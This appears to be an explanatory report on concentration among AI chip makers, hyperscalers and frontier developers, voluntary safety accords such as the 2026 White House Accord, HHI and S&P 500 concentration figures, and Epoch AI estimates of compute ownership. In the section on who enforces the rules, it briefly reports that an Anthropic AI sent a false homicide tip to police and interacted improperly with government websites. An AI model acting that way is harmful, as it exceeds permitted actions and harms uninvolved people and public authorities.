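# Concentration among the largest AI and technology firms and whether the industry can regulate itself

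## The firms, the voluntary safety rules and the argument about them

A few companies, most of them American, design the chips, own the data centres and train the models on which modern artificial intelligence (AI) depends. They also write many of the safety rules for those models. As of autumn 2026, no federal law in the United States required developers to get permission before releasing a new model, so safety at the national level depended largely on what the companies promised and whether they kept their promises. Critics think that such a small number of large firms cannot be relied on to enforce their own promises, and they want public regulation. Others disagree, either because they expect the firms to police one another or because they distrust the regulator.

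### Chip makers, hyperscalers and frontier developers

The term "AI company" covers several kinds of business. Chip makers design the specialised processors that train and run AI models. Nvidia is the largest and AMD a smaller rival, and both contract out manufacturing, mainly to the Taiwanese firm TSMC. Hyperscalers own very large data centres filled with these chips, and use the computing capacity themselves or rent it out. The hyperscalers relevant here are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Frontier developers train the most capable models. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, through its DeepMind unit; Meta; and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House lists under the name of his rocket company, SpaceX.

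Google belongs to all three groups: it designs its own AI chips, runs its own data centres and trains the Gemini models. Amazon and Microsoft also design chips for their data centres, and Meta is both a hyperscaler and a developer. Investment also ties the groups together. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) lists Microsoft as an investor in OpenAI, Google's parent Alphabet as an investor in Anthropic, and Nvidia as an investor in two smaller developers, Inflection AI and Cohere. OpenAI and Anthropic were still start-ups in 2023, but by September 2026 both were looking at valuations above a trillion dollars, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, Axios, 2026).

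These differences affect how each firm can carry out or enforce a safety rule. A developer can test a model or hold it back. A hyperscaler can refuse to rent out computing capacity, and a chip maker can refuse to sell chips. In principle, a supplier could punish a developer that broke a safety commitment, but a supplier that owns part of the developer or trains competing models has mixed motives. The differences also affect which firms appear in statistics. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had sold shares to the public by September 2026, so a count of the largest listed firms at that date omits two of the developers most prominent in the safety debate.

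### Who writes the rules and who enforces them

Self-regulation means that firms write, apply and enforce their own rules, alone or through a body they control, without being legally required to. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, Anthropic decides which safeguards its models need as they become more capable, judges whether it has met its own standard, and can rewrite the policy. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that the law does not require a firm to make.

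Under supervised self-regulation, an industry body still writes and enforces the rules, but a public agency can overrule or punish it. For example, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body, sets rules for American stockbrokers and fines those who break them, while the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. Under public regulation, the rules rest on law and a public authority enforces them. A drug company, for instance, may not sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration has approved it.

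People often confuse these categories, and a plan from 2026 shows why that causes trouble. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* raised the prospect that the industry and the Trump administration would soon agree on a FINRA-style regulator for frontier AI. That would have been supervised self-regulation if a public agency oversaw the new body, as the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees FINRA. The government's part then stalled. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of press reports, relays an account from unnamed insiders. They said the White House had drafted an executive order for a public-private body, but Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang objected publicly. Officials then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves first,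 according to the same account.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic went ahead with plans for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) still gave FINRA as the model. But *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (The Information, 2026) reported that the body would have no government oversight and that its founders hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Without the kind of oversight that the Securities and Exchange Commission has over FINRA, the body would be plain self-regulation.

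The line between voluntary and compulsory rules has also blurred. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police and had interacted improperly with government websites. The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that companies must report such incidents and remedy the harm, and that this was "not optional". The Axios columnists VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, found the demand striking because President Trump had endorsed a voluntary system only weeks before. They name no statute behind the demand, and without one it is closer to political pressure than to public regulation.

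### The main voluntary regimes

- July 2023: the White House voluntary commitments. Seven companies signed at first, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta, and eight more joined in September. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also set up an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.
- From September 2023: company safety frameworks. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy that month. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.
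- May 2024: the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies from several countries made at a summit in Seoul.
- 29 September 2026: the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also known by the title of its text, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it.
- 4 December 2026: the Dumfries House Principles, which King Charles III launched at Buckingham Palace before executives from six AI and technology companies. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) notes that their purpose is not to shape a future regulatory system.

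Governments have taken part in most of these voluntary safety rules without making them compulsory. Six governments and ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have backed a "Paris call for AI safety and security", which is also voluntary. Google and Meta had not signed it when BetaKit published *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

The September Accord provoked most of the recent argument. The one-page accord commits each company to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Asked whether it bound anyone, Trump replied, "I think it's morally binding," according to the progressive news site Common Dreams (2026). Anthropic's chief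 executive Dario Amodei called it only "a start". On 3 December the companies and the White House agreed on dates for putting it into effect. The first is 31 December 2026, for hiring the auditors, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

### The argument in five steps

The numbered points below are a rough reconstruction of the case against relying on such promises. Different people hold different parts of the argument, often without mentioning the rest.

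1. A few firms hold much of the market value and the computing capacity in AI.
2. A voluntary rule holds only if someone outside the firm can punish a breach, whether rivals, customers, investors, insurers or the state.
3. Concentration weakens those outside pressures.
4. Voluntary rules among these firms are therefore unreliable.
5. Public regulation can supply the missing sanction.

*Tackle Corporate Concentration Across the Entire AI Stack*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, states the argument's starting point strongly. It holds that large firms use their data and money to control key inputs at every level of the "stack", the chain of inputs that an AI product needs, from chips to data to models. It also holds that mergers and circular spending deals, in which firms finance one another's purchases, strengthen that control. This is a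 claim about market power, and the report does not connect it to voluntary safety rules. Market power also differs from a large share of the stock market. Two firms can both be enormous and still compete hard, or sell unrelated products, so premise 1 needs to specify which markets the firms dominate before it can support premise 3.

Few people state premise 2 outright, and the nearest statement comes from a defender of the Accord. The libertarian Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* welcomes voluntary rules partly because they may be legally enforceable. Once a company has made a public promise, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could punish it for breaking that promise. Cato also favors the rules because they are flexible and let a company choose its own auditor without a government licensing scheme. On this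 view, an outside sanction matters but the law already provides one, so the step to premise 4 fails. The strength of this reply depends on how precise the promises are and how willing the commission is to act. Cato concedes that the Accord leaves open when and how the government may intervene.

A more direct objection to premise 2 is that a firm might keep a safety rule without outside enforcement because an accident would do it serious damage. Vipra and Korinek acknowledge that producers in a concentrated market may take more account of the safety risks they create, whereas competitive pressure can push them to release products sooner and spend less on safety research. The objection is weaker when the possible harm is very large, because a firm can lose no more than everything it owns, and a catastrophe could cause other people far greater losses.

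Vipra and Korinek offer the most developed argument that concentration weakens outside pressure. Training a leading model costs a great deal, but serving one more user costs little, so the average cost falls as the number of users grows. The biggest producer can therefore undercut smaller ones, and the market for the most capable models tends towards one firm or a handful. Customers then have fewer alternatives, and a producer that expects to keep them has less reason to spend on quality, which Vipra and Korinek define to include safety, privacy and reliability. They conclude that the makers of the most advanced models may need to be regulated like public utilities, such as water and electricity companies. They expected intense competition among less advanced models.

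This mechanism works through customers. It explains less about investors, who could push firms away from safety. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece, cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80 per cent of which cannot be cancelled. Shareholders who expect quarterly results from such spending would have reason to resist a pause, the piece argues, even one that the company's own safety researchers recommended. If that is right, investor pressure could undermine voluntary rules largely regardless of the number of firms.

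Politicians mostly reject self-regulation without arguing from market concentration. "Self-regulation? That's a recipe for disaster," Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote on the day of the Accord. In a later note, Warren (2026) added that existing laws already apply to frontier models and that Congress should do more. In her op-ed for *Time*, as TAG24's *Elizabeth Warren urges lawmakers to tax AI* summarises it, she worries about the concentration of wealth, and her first remedy is a tax. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, links regulation to market concentration more directly. She says that because a few companies have dominated the market for too long, every AI company should need a public charter to operate, much as a bank does. Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* describes a scheme with government testing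 before release and, for the worst offences, loss of the charter. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, supports it and points out that banks, drug makers and nuclear operators already have to meet public terms.

Graham Steele, a critic at the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, accepts that industry bodies could do part of the job of regulating AI, but never all of it. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) is also wary of any system that would entrench today's leading firms at the public's expense.

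### Two replies

One reply is that premise 1 supports self-regulation, because a few firms can agree on rules, and watch one another keep them, more easily than many firms could. Live Science's opinion piece *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* adds that the firms have a motive to do so, since one company's disaster would discredit all of them. It calls the largest firms "hostages of one another".

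The other reply is that large firms also capture regulators, so that a public authority ends up serving the companies it oversees. Vipra and Korinek, who favour regulation, take this danger seriously. It also reveals a tension in the argument, which relies on the state for the remedy (premise 5) even though the state is one of the outside punishers (premise 2), all of which concentration weakens (premise 3). A defender of the argument has to explain why firms that can weaken informal pressure from government would have less influence over a statute and an agency with the power to enforce it.

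## How concentration is measured, and how much stock market value a few firms hold

The case against voluntary rules starts from the premise that a few firms hold much of the market value and computing capacity in AI. Market value is easier to check because stock exchanges publish prices, but it is harder to say what follows from it. Ten companies make up about 39% of the leading American stock index, close to the highest share on record. Yet the same index would count as extremely unconcentrated under the test that American competition authorities apply to mergers. Both statements are correct because the two measures work differently.

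### Three measures of concentration

All three measures start from a list of firms and each firm's percentage share of some total, such as sales, chips or stock market value. The concentration ratio is the sum of the largest few shares. For the top four firms, where s1 is the share of the largest firm, s2 the share of the next largest and so on:

CR4 = s1 + s2 + s3 + s4

Newspapers use the concentration ratio when they report the share of the stock market held by the ten largest companies. The ratio is easy to understand, but the choice of four firms or ten is arbitrary, and the result is the same however the total is divided among those firms.

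The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) covers all N firms and squares each share before adding:

HHI = s1² + s2² + s3² + … + sN²

Squaring market shares gives large firms extra weight. One firm with 40% of the market contributes 1,600 points, while four firms with 10% each contribute 400 in total. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of a thousand equal firms scores 10.

Few people have a feeling for what 1,600 points means, so economists often convert the index into an effective number of firms:

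Effective number = 10,000 ÷ HHI

The result is the number of equal-sized firms that would give the same HHI. Two invented industries, each with 24 firms, show why the choice of measure matters.

| | Industry A | Industry B |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of the four largest firms | 20%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 65%, 5%, 5%, 5% |
| Other firms | twenty with 1% each | twenty with 1% each |
| Top-four share | 80% | 80% |
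| HHI | 1,620 | 4,320 |
| Effective number of firms | 6.2 | 2.3 |

The top-four share is 80% in both industry A and industry B. A customer in A who falls out with a supplier can turn to three others of the same size, but the leader's customers in B would have to move to firms that together serve barely a third of the market.

### The threshold in American merger policy

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) use the HHI to screen mergers. *Guideline 1* of their 2023 merger guidelines defines a market with an HHI above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Five firms of equal size give an HHI of 2,000, and six give 1,667. The agencies presume that a merger will harm competition if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves the market's HHI above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30% of the market. The companies can try to rebut the presumption.

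When firms with shares a and b merge, the HHI rises by 2ab, because (a + b)² exceeds a² + b² by that amount. Industry A, at 1,620, is below the threshold. If any two of its four leaders merged, the index would rise by 2 × 20 × 20 = 800 points to 2,420, and the merger would face the presumption.

The 1,800 threshold is a convention, and there is no reason to think that competition changes abruptly at that level. The threshold dates from 1982, when merger guidelines first used the HHI. The agencies raised their thresholds in 2010 and returned to the original ones in 2023. The Department of Justice attributes the return to "experience and evidence developed since" 2010, but the guideline does not present that evidence.

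The threshold survived the change of administration in 2025. In February, Andrew Ferguson, President Trump's pick for FTC chairman, announced that the 2023 guidelines remained in effect and argued that rewriting them often would damage the agencies' credibility. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, reports that the guidelines still shape merger review. Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), a review of the third quarter of 2026, still relies on them for the rules on mergers with failing firms.

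### The ten largest companies in autumn 2026

The Standard and Poor's 500 index (S&P 500) covers 500 large companies listed in the United States. A company's weight in the index is the value of its freely traded shares divided by the total for all the companies. Large blocks of shares that founders or other insiders keep do not count.

On 2 November 2026 the ten largest companies made up 39% of the S&P 500, and six technology firms (Nvidia, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta) made up 30.8%, according to finanzen.at's *These 6 Stocks Make Up a Big Share of the S&P 500* (2026). Two years earlier the top ten had held about 36.4% and the same six 30.2%. The six firms' share barely changed, so most of the increase in the top ten's share came from companies further down the list, of which finanzen.at names Broadcom, Tesla and Eli Lilly. Broadcom designs AI chips, but Tesla makes cars and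 Eli Lilly makes medicines, so not all of the increase reflects the size of AI firms.

*The AI boom helped lift retirement accounts* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), published in *Fortune* on 25 November, also put the top ten stocks' share at 39%. UA.News' summary of the article, *In the US, ten stocks account for 39%*, adds that the five largest technology companies accounted for 29%.

These round figures do not show how sharply values moved. Phillips (2026), in *Nvidia Just Lost Nearly Half Its Value*, reported on 22 November that Nvidia had lost nearly half its value after 6 October, and its weight in the index fell to about 5%. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down during those weeks and later returned. The shares then jumped by 31%, which UA.News reported added about $950 billion to the company's value, while the whole index rose by 4.7%. Liverance (2026), in *Jack Bogle Told Investors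 to Own the Market 'Warts and All'*, calculated that for someone with $1 million in an index fund, about $16,000 of one day's gain came from Nvidia. This is consistent with a 31% rise in a 5% holding, which adds about 1.6% to the fund. Oddly, the top-ten share is 39% both before and after this swing. Either other large companies gained what Nvidia lost, or the later figure uses older weights.

Measures of concentration also depend on whether they count companies or stocks. The S&P 500 contains 503 stocks from 500 companies, because a few companies have more than one class of share. Alphabet has two, so a list of the "ten largest stocks" that includes both covers only nine companies. *S&P 500 Companies By Weight* (2026) ranks Alphabet's two classes fifth and sixth on 7 May 2026, at 3.73% and 3.46% of the index. Their combined weight of 7.19% put Alphabet second to Nvidia (7.78%) and ahead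 of Apple (6.41%), Microsoft (4.59%) and Amazon (4.36%).

### Comparison with the 1930s, the 1960s and 2000

The 39% share is slightly below the recent peak. Frawley (2026), in *The 'Great Narrowing'*, an analysis for RBC Wealth Management, gives 40.7% for the end of 2025, the highest year-end figure since that series began in 1990. The top ten held about 19% in 1990. Their share rose to about 27% at one point in 2000, at the height of the dot-com boom, and ended that year at about 23%. It was back to 19% by the end of 2015 and then more than doubled over the next decade.

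Longer records make today's concentration look less exceptional. *In the Shadows of Giants* (2026), by Tim Edwards and Nick Didio of S&P Dow Jones Indices, which runs the index, goes back to June 1965. It describes the ten largest companies of that time as "almost half of the index", but the weights it lists for them add up to 38.2%. On its figures, the top-ten share was almost identical in June 1965 and June 2025. In between, the share fell by more than 18 percentage points over two decades, and it regained 20 points after 2015.

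The best data for the 1930s cover the whole American stock market instead of the S&P 500. Morningstar's *Stock Market Concentration Has Surpassed Its 1930s Peak* (2026) finds that the ten largest companies reached 37.7% of total market value on 31 October 2025, just above the previous month-end record of 37.3% on 31 May 1932. The earlier peak came almost three years after the crash of 1929, so concentration can also be high after a market falls, if small companies lose a larger fraction of their value than large ones.

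| Date | Share of the ten largest | Share of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 May 1932 | 37.3% | Whole US market | Morningstar |
| June 1965 | 38.2% | S&P 500 | Edwards and Didio |
| End of 2000 | about 23% | S&P 500 | Frawley |
| End of 2015 | about 19% | S&P 500 | Frawley |
| 31 October 2025 | 37.7% | Whole US market | Morningstar |
| End of 2025 | 40.7% | S&P 500 | Frawley |
| 2 November 2026 | 39% | S&P 500 | finanzen.at |

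The two series are not directly comparable. The whole market includes thousands of small companies, so the same ten firms make up a smaller share of it.

In early October 2026, shortly before Nvidia's fall, Hindustan Times' *S&P 500 concentration hits record* reported that Nvidia, Apple and Microsoft together made up more than 21% of the index. It named the mid-1980s as the only comparable case, when IBM, AT&T and ExxonMobil made up 13.4%. But in June 1965, AT&T, General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey (later Exxon) made up 20.5%, by Edwards and Didio's weights. If both figures are right, the 2026 share was still a record, but by a small margin.

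Three of the ten largest companies of 1965 later went into bankruptcy proceedings, and the ten companies' average weight in the index, counting the companies that split off from them, fell from 3.8% to 0.24%. None of the ten largest companies of June 2025 was in the index in 1965, even through a predecessor. Edwards and Didio conclude that an index fund will come to hold the next giants without investors having to identify them. Their employer earns fees from such funds, but the record of turnover does not depend on that advice. The record suggests that a large share of the stock market offers a company little protection against decline over several decades, though that may be too long to matter for a safety rule on models that developers replace every few months.

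The 1965 comparison understates how much more today's leaders have in common. The leaders in 1965 were a telephone company, a car maker, three oil companies, a computer maker, a chemicals firm, a department store chain, an electrical manufacturer and a maker of film. Frawley points out that most of today's leaders depend on AI, so a disappointment in AI would hit them together. Official sector statistics do not capture this well. Morningstar notes that they class Alphabet and Meta as communication services and Amazon as consumer goods, so figures for the "technology sector" omit three of the six big technology firms.

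### Share of value and share of earnings

A company's market value reflects the profits investors expect in the future, so its current earnings are a firmer guide to its present place in the economy. In 2015 the ten largest companies in the S&P 500 accounted for about 19% of both the index's total market value and its earnings. In 2025, according to Frawley, the ten largest made up about 41% of the value, but analysts expected them to bring in about 32% of the earnings.

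The other 490 companies had 59% of the value but 68% of the earnings, so investors were paying almost one and a half times as much for each dollar of expected earnings at a top-ten company as at the rest. They may have expected faster growth, thought the profits safer, or simply been too optimistic. Frawley does not take concentration alone as evidence of a bubble, since the biggest companies are very profitable and have strong balance sheets.

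Both figures are high compared with 2015. The rise in the companies' share of earnings from 19% to 32% supports the argument that a few companies have become much more important to the American economy, and that argument would still hold if share prices fell. The remaining nine points of their share of market value depend on investors' expectations, which can change quickly, as the fall in Nvidia's shares shows.

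### Why the merger threshold does not fit a stock index

The HHI of the S&P 500 is very low. Suppose the ten largest companies hold 39% of the index's value in equal parts, or 3.9% each. Their squared shares add up to 10 × 3.9² = 152. If the other 490 divide the remaining 61% equally, each has about 0.12%, and together they add only about 8. The total is about 160, which gives 10,000 ÷ 160, or roughly 63 effective companies.

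Dividing weight equally gives the lowest possible sum of squares, so the true HHI must be at least 160 and the effective number at most 63. On 7 May 2026 the squared weights of the five largest companies alone added up to 193. Adding the smallest possible contribution from all the others brings the HHI to at least 203 and the effective number to at most 49. The ten companies of 1965 contributed 201 points to the HHI, compared with 146 if their weights had been equal, mainly because AT&T held 9.1% of the index.

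All of these figures are far below 1,800. A merger between Nvidia and Alphabet at their May 2026 weights would have added 112 points and left the concentration index below 600. Five companies of equal value would have to make up about 95% of the S&P 500 to bring that index to 1,800 on their own.

The S&P 500's low HHI does not show that the American economy is competitive. The merger test applies to a relevant market, which is a group of products that customers can substitute for one another. The S&P 500 is not a relevant market because its companies mostly sell different things. Eli Lilly sells medicines, for example, and Broadcom sells chips. The index's HHI measures how investors' money is spread across these companies, so neither a low HHI nor a high top-ten share shows whether their customers have a choice.

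Competition authorities look at much smaller areas. In November 2025 OhioHealth, a system of 16 hospitals, announced a deal to take over Fairfield Medical Center in southeastern Ohio. Neither would show up in national figures, but they competed locally. According to Mondaq, the FTC worried that the deal would lead to higher costs, poorer care and a larger OhioHealth share of inpatient admissions in and around Fairfield County. Although the medical centre was losing money, the FTC pressed it to look for another buyer, and it found one with no hospitals in the area.

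### Size, concentration and market power

People conflate four ideas when they talk about "Big Tech". Size is an absolute amount, such as Nvidia's market value of $5 trillion in late 2025. Aggregate concentration is the share of a whole economy or stock market that its largest firms hold, whatever they sell. Market concentration is the largest firms' share of a single market, where their products compete. Market power is the ability to raise prices or worsen terms without losing so many customers that the change is unprofitable. The 39% figure measures aggregate concentration, but premise 3 of the argument, that concentration weakens the outside pressures on a firm, depends on the firm having market power or something like it.

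Apple shows how different these ideas can be. It is one of the six technology firms and made up over 6% of the index in May 2026, but it is not a leading developer of AI models. It may have a lot of power over the sale of phones and apps, but that gives it no say over how OpenAI tests a model. Tesla was among the ten largest companies in June 2025. It develops software for self-driving cars but does not train frontier models, although Elon Musk runs both Tesla and xAI. That top ten also included a bank, JPMorgan Chase, and Warren Buffett's conglomerate, Berkshire Hathaway.

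The opposite problem arises with OpenAI and Anthropic, which had no weight in any stock index while they were unlisted. Even after a company goes public, it may wait years to enter the S&P 500. Google went public in 2004 and entered in 2006. Tesla went public in 2010 and entered in December 2020, when its weight rose from zero to 1.58% overnight without any change in its business. A newly listed AI developer whose founders and early investors kept most of the shares would also have less weight than its full valuation suggests, because the index counts only freely traded shares. xAI is difficult to measure for another reason. It belongs to SpaceX, whose value also depends on rockets and satellites, so no share price reflects the AI business alone.

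Six companies signed the White House Accord, but only Google, Meta and Nvidia are also among the six technology firms in the stock market figure. The other three firms in the figure, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, did not sign. The figure is therefore a poor guide to which companies' promises matter.

Even within a properly defined market, concentration alone does not show whether firms have market power. Suppose two firms rent out identical computing time, which costs each of them $2 an hour to provide, and share the market equally. The HHI is 5,000, far above the threshold. If one charges $3, the other can take all its customers by charging $2.90, and the first will respond by charging $2.80. In the mathematician Joseph Bertrand's 1883 model, this undercutting stops only when the price reaches $2, leaving neither firm with market power.

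The result holds only if the products are interchangeable, customers can switch freely, and each firm has enough spare capacity to serve the whole market. If chips are scarce, neither firm can take on all the other's customers, and prices stay above cost. The two firms may also learn that undercutting hurts them both and stop doing it without communicating. The HHI is 5,000 in all these cases. A high HHI signals that market power is likely, and the merger guidelines treat it as a presumption that evidence can overturn.

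Low prices would not show that products are safe either. Customers who can switch freely can punish a developer for a dangerous product, but only if they notice the danger and care about it. Two developers competing fiercely could each have strong reasons to shorten their tests. Market power is more relevant to the argument than stock market value, but it is not sufficient evidence on its own.

### What stock market value can and cannot show

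A company with a high share price can raise capital cheaply by issuing relatively few new shares, and it can buy other companies with its own stock. Some of these firms have more money than they plan to spend. Nvidia authorised a further $150 billion for share buybacks, which Hindustan Times reported as the largest such increase in history. Access to capital matters in AI because training and serving leading models is so expensive. Companies do not need to be listed to get it, though, since OpenAI and Anthropic reached enormous valuations by raising money privately.

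A fine fixed in dollars also has less force against a larger company. A $1 billion fine would put many start-ups out of business, but it is only 0.02% of the market value of a company worth $5 trillion. This matters if premise 2 is right and voluntary rules need an outside sanction. The effect does not depend on how many rivals the company has, and it would weaken a public regulator with a low cap on fines as much as a private body.

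Market value also matters politically, partly because governments dislike seeing large companies fail and partly because the retirement savings of millions of workers now depend on these companies, as *Your 401(k) is funding the AI boom* (Garfinkle, 2026) describes. Aggregate concentration is the right measure for this purpose, since a politician who fears a fall in the stock market has no reason to care whether Apple and Nvidia sell competing products.

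Share prices reflect what investors expect and do not measure who controls a technology. A company's value can halve in weeks if investors come to doubt future demand for chips or lose confidence in the management, even if no customer has moved to another supplier. For the same reason, a rising share price does not show that a firm has gained more control over AI.

Market value also doesn't indicate whether a company will keep a safety rule. A company with a high valuation has more to lose from a disaster, but it also has more to lose from a long pause in development if its price already assumes rapid growth. Investors can punish a company. A 31% rise worth $950 billion implies that Nvidia was worth only about $3 trillion beforehand, and had therefore lost nearly $950 billion since early October. But the size of that swing doesn't show whether investors would also punish a developer that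 broke a safety commitment and released a profitable model sooner.

The stock market figures confirm the first half of premise 1, taken literally, because a few firms hold a share of market value with few precedents in the past century. Most of them, however, became large through phones, software, advertising and online shopping. To get from there to premise 3, a critic needs market share figures for something that AI developers and their customers cannot easily get elsewhere, such as advanced chips, computing time or the most capable models.

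## Who makes, owns and uses AI compute

No exchange publishes figures for AI compute. The fullest public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks how many AI chips exist, which companies own them and which developers use them. At the end of 2025, five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute, while the five American developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world total. Only Google and Meta belong to both groups. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the compute they use, much of it from companies that train competing models.

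### The H100-equivalent

Adding up chips one by one would be misleading because some are many times faster than others. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts them all into a common unit based on Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak 8-bit speed of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit speed of an H100)

The H100 performs at most 1,979 trillion operations per second. Google's seventh-generation TPU, the chip it designs for its own data centres, is about 2.3 times as fast, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Amazon's Trainium2 performs 1,299 trillion operations per second, so a million of those count as about 660,000.

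These speeds come from chip specifications. In practice, a chip may spend much of its time waiting for data from memory or other chips, and software also affects performance. Epoch has since built a second index, which estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model works through a long task as an agent. A Russian summary, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), reports that between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the capacity of all AI chips sold to date grew 2.6-fold by peak speed but 4.6-fold by the new index. It puts the share supplied by Blackwell, Nvidia's latest family of chips, at 50% of the total by peak speed and about 73% by the index.

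The new index is also a model, and in a test with Kimi K3, one Blackwell system achieved only about half the output the index predicted. Still, the gap between 50% and 73% is large enough that shares in H100-equivalents probably understate the position of whoever has the newest chips.

### How Epoch estimates ownership

Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia has sold using the company's reported revenue and chip prices from analysts and the press. At $30,000 a chip, for example, $30 billion of sales would mean a million chips.

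Estimating each buyer's share of the chips is harder because Nvidia does not publish it. Nvidia said that its five largest cloud and hyperscale customers accounted for a little over half of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to January 2026. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates for individual customers, such as Bloomberg's figure of 19% of Nvidia's total revenue for Microsoft, and checks them against each company's capital spending. On the analysts' 2024 figures, Meta would have spent a smaller part of its budget on Nvidia chips in 2025. Epoch thought that unlikely during a surge in AI spending, so it raised Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre sales from about 11% to 13%. It also allows for the 5–10% discount that the biggest buyers get, which means that each dollar buys them 3–6% more chips than average.

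For custom chips, Epoch simply assigns all TPUs to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon. It then runs the whole calculation many times with different plausible inputs and reports the median and a range that covers 90% of the results. For chip sales, the top of that range is usually about twice the bottom.

These ranges leave out uncertainty about how many of the chips sold are running. Chip makers record a sale when they deliver the hardware, often to a firm that assembles servers, and the chips may not start running for months. By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), about 16 million of those were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

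American export controls bar the sale of the best chips to China, so official figures miss any that are smuggled in. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' official holdings at just over 5% of the world total, or about a million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI later estimated that smugglers may have brought in another 300,000 to 1.6 million in 2024 and 2025, so the true Chinese total could be more than double the official one. The hyperscalers' share would not change, since Epoch assumes the smuggled chips came through smaller buyers.

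Those smaller buyers make up an "other" category that holds roughly a quarter of Nvidia's compute and that nobody has fully broken down. Much of this compute probably belongs to "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, and some to projects promoted by governments outside the United States. Epoch tracks the largest neocloud, CoreWeave, separately and estimates that it has about 850,000 H100-equivalents.

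### The five largest owners

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers held 63% of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. An earlier edition, in Epoch AI's newsletter, showed their share rising from about 60% to about two-thirds. The exact share is therefore uncertain by several points, but both editions show a rise.

The figures for Google and Meta below come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The others are Epoch estimates reported in Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026). The last column divides each figure by 20 million.

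| Owner | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 million | about 25% |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | about 17% |
| Amazon | about 2.5 million | about 12% |
| Meta | 2.3 million | about 12% |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | about 5% |

In late November 2026, Epoch's ownership series still ended with the fourth quarter of 2025. Much can change in that time. If capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, more than 60% of the mid-2026 total was less than a year old. The evidence on ownership since the series ended is mixed. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports that the same five companies made $230 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier. But Nvidia said that other customers had led its growth in the quarter to January, and Anthropic has begun to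 order its own TPUs, so some of Google's chips will belong to another company.

The five owners contribute about 1,200 points to the HHI. No other company holds more than about 5%, so the others together can add at most about 150. That puts the index below 1,400, which is under the 1,800-point merger threshold. Seven or eight owners with equal shares would produce a similar index.

Carmi Levy, an independent analyst quoted by Network World, calls the hyperscalers "essentially the only game in town" and thinks they can influence prices, terms and availability. The HHI alone doesn't support this view, but it counts all compute as if it were for rent. Meta had no cloud business in 2025, and Google keeps about half of its AI capacity for itself, so developers seeking a supplier had fewer options than the index suggests. Rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026.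 Epoch AI attributes the rise to demand, above all from OpenAI and Anthropic. A shortage would raise prices even if the owners competed hard.

### The five largest developers

Counting the users of AI chips requires different evidence from counting their owners, because a developer may use chips that someone else owns, and an owner may use its chips for something other than frontier AI. Meta, for instance, needs many chips to choose the posts and advertisements people see on Instagram and Facebook.

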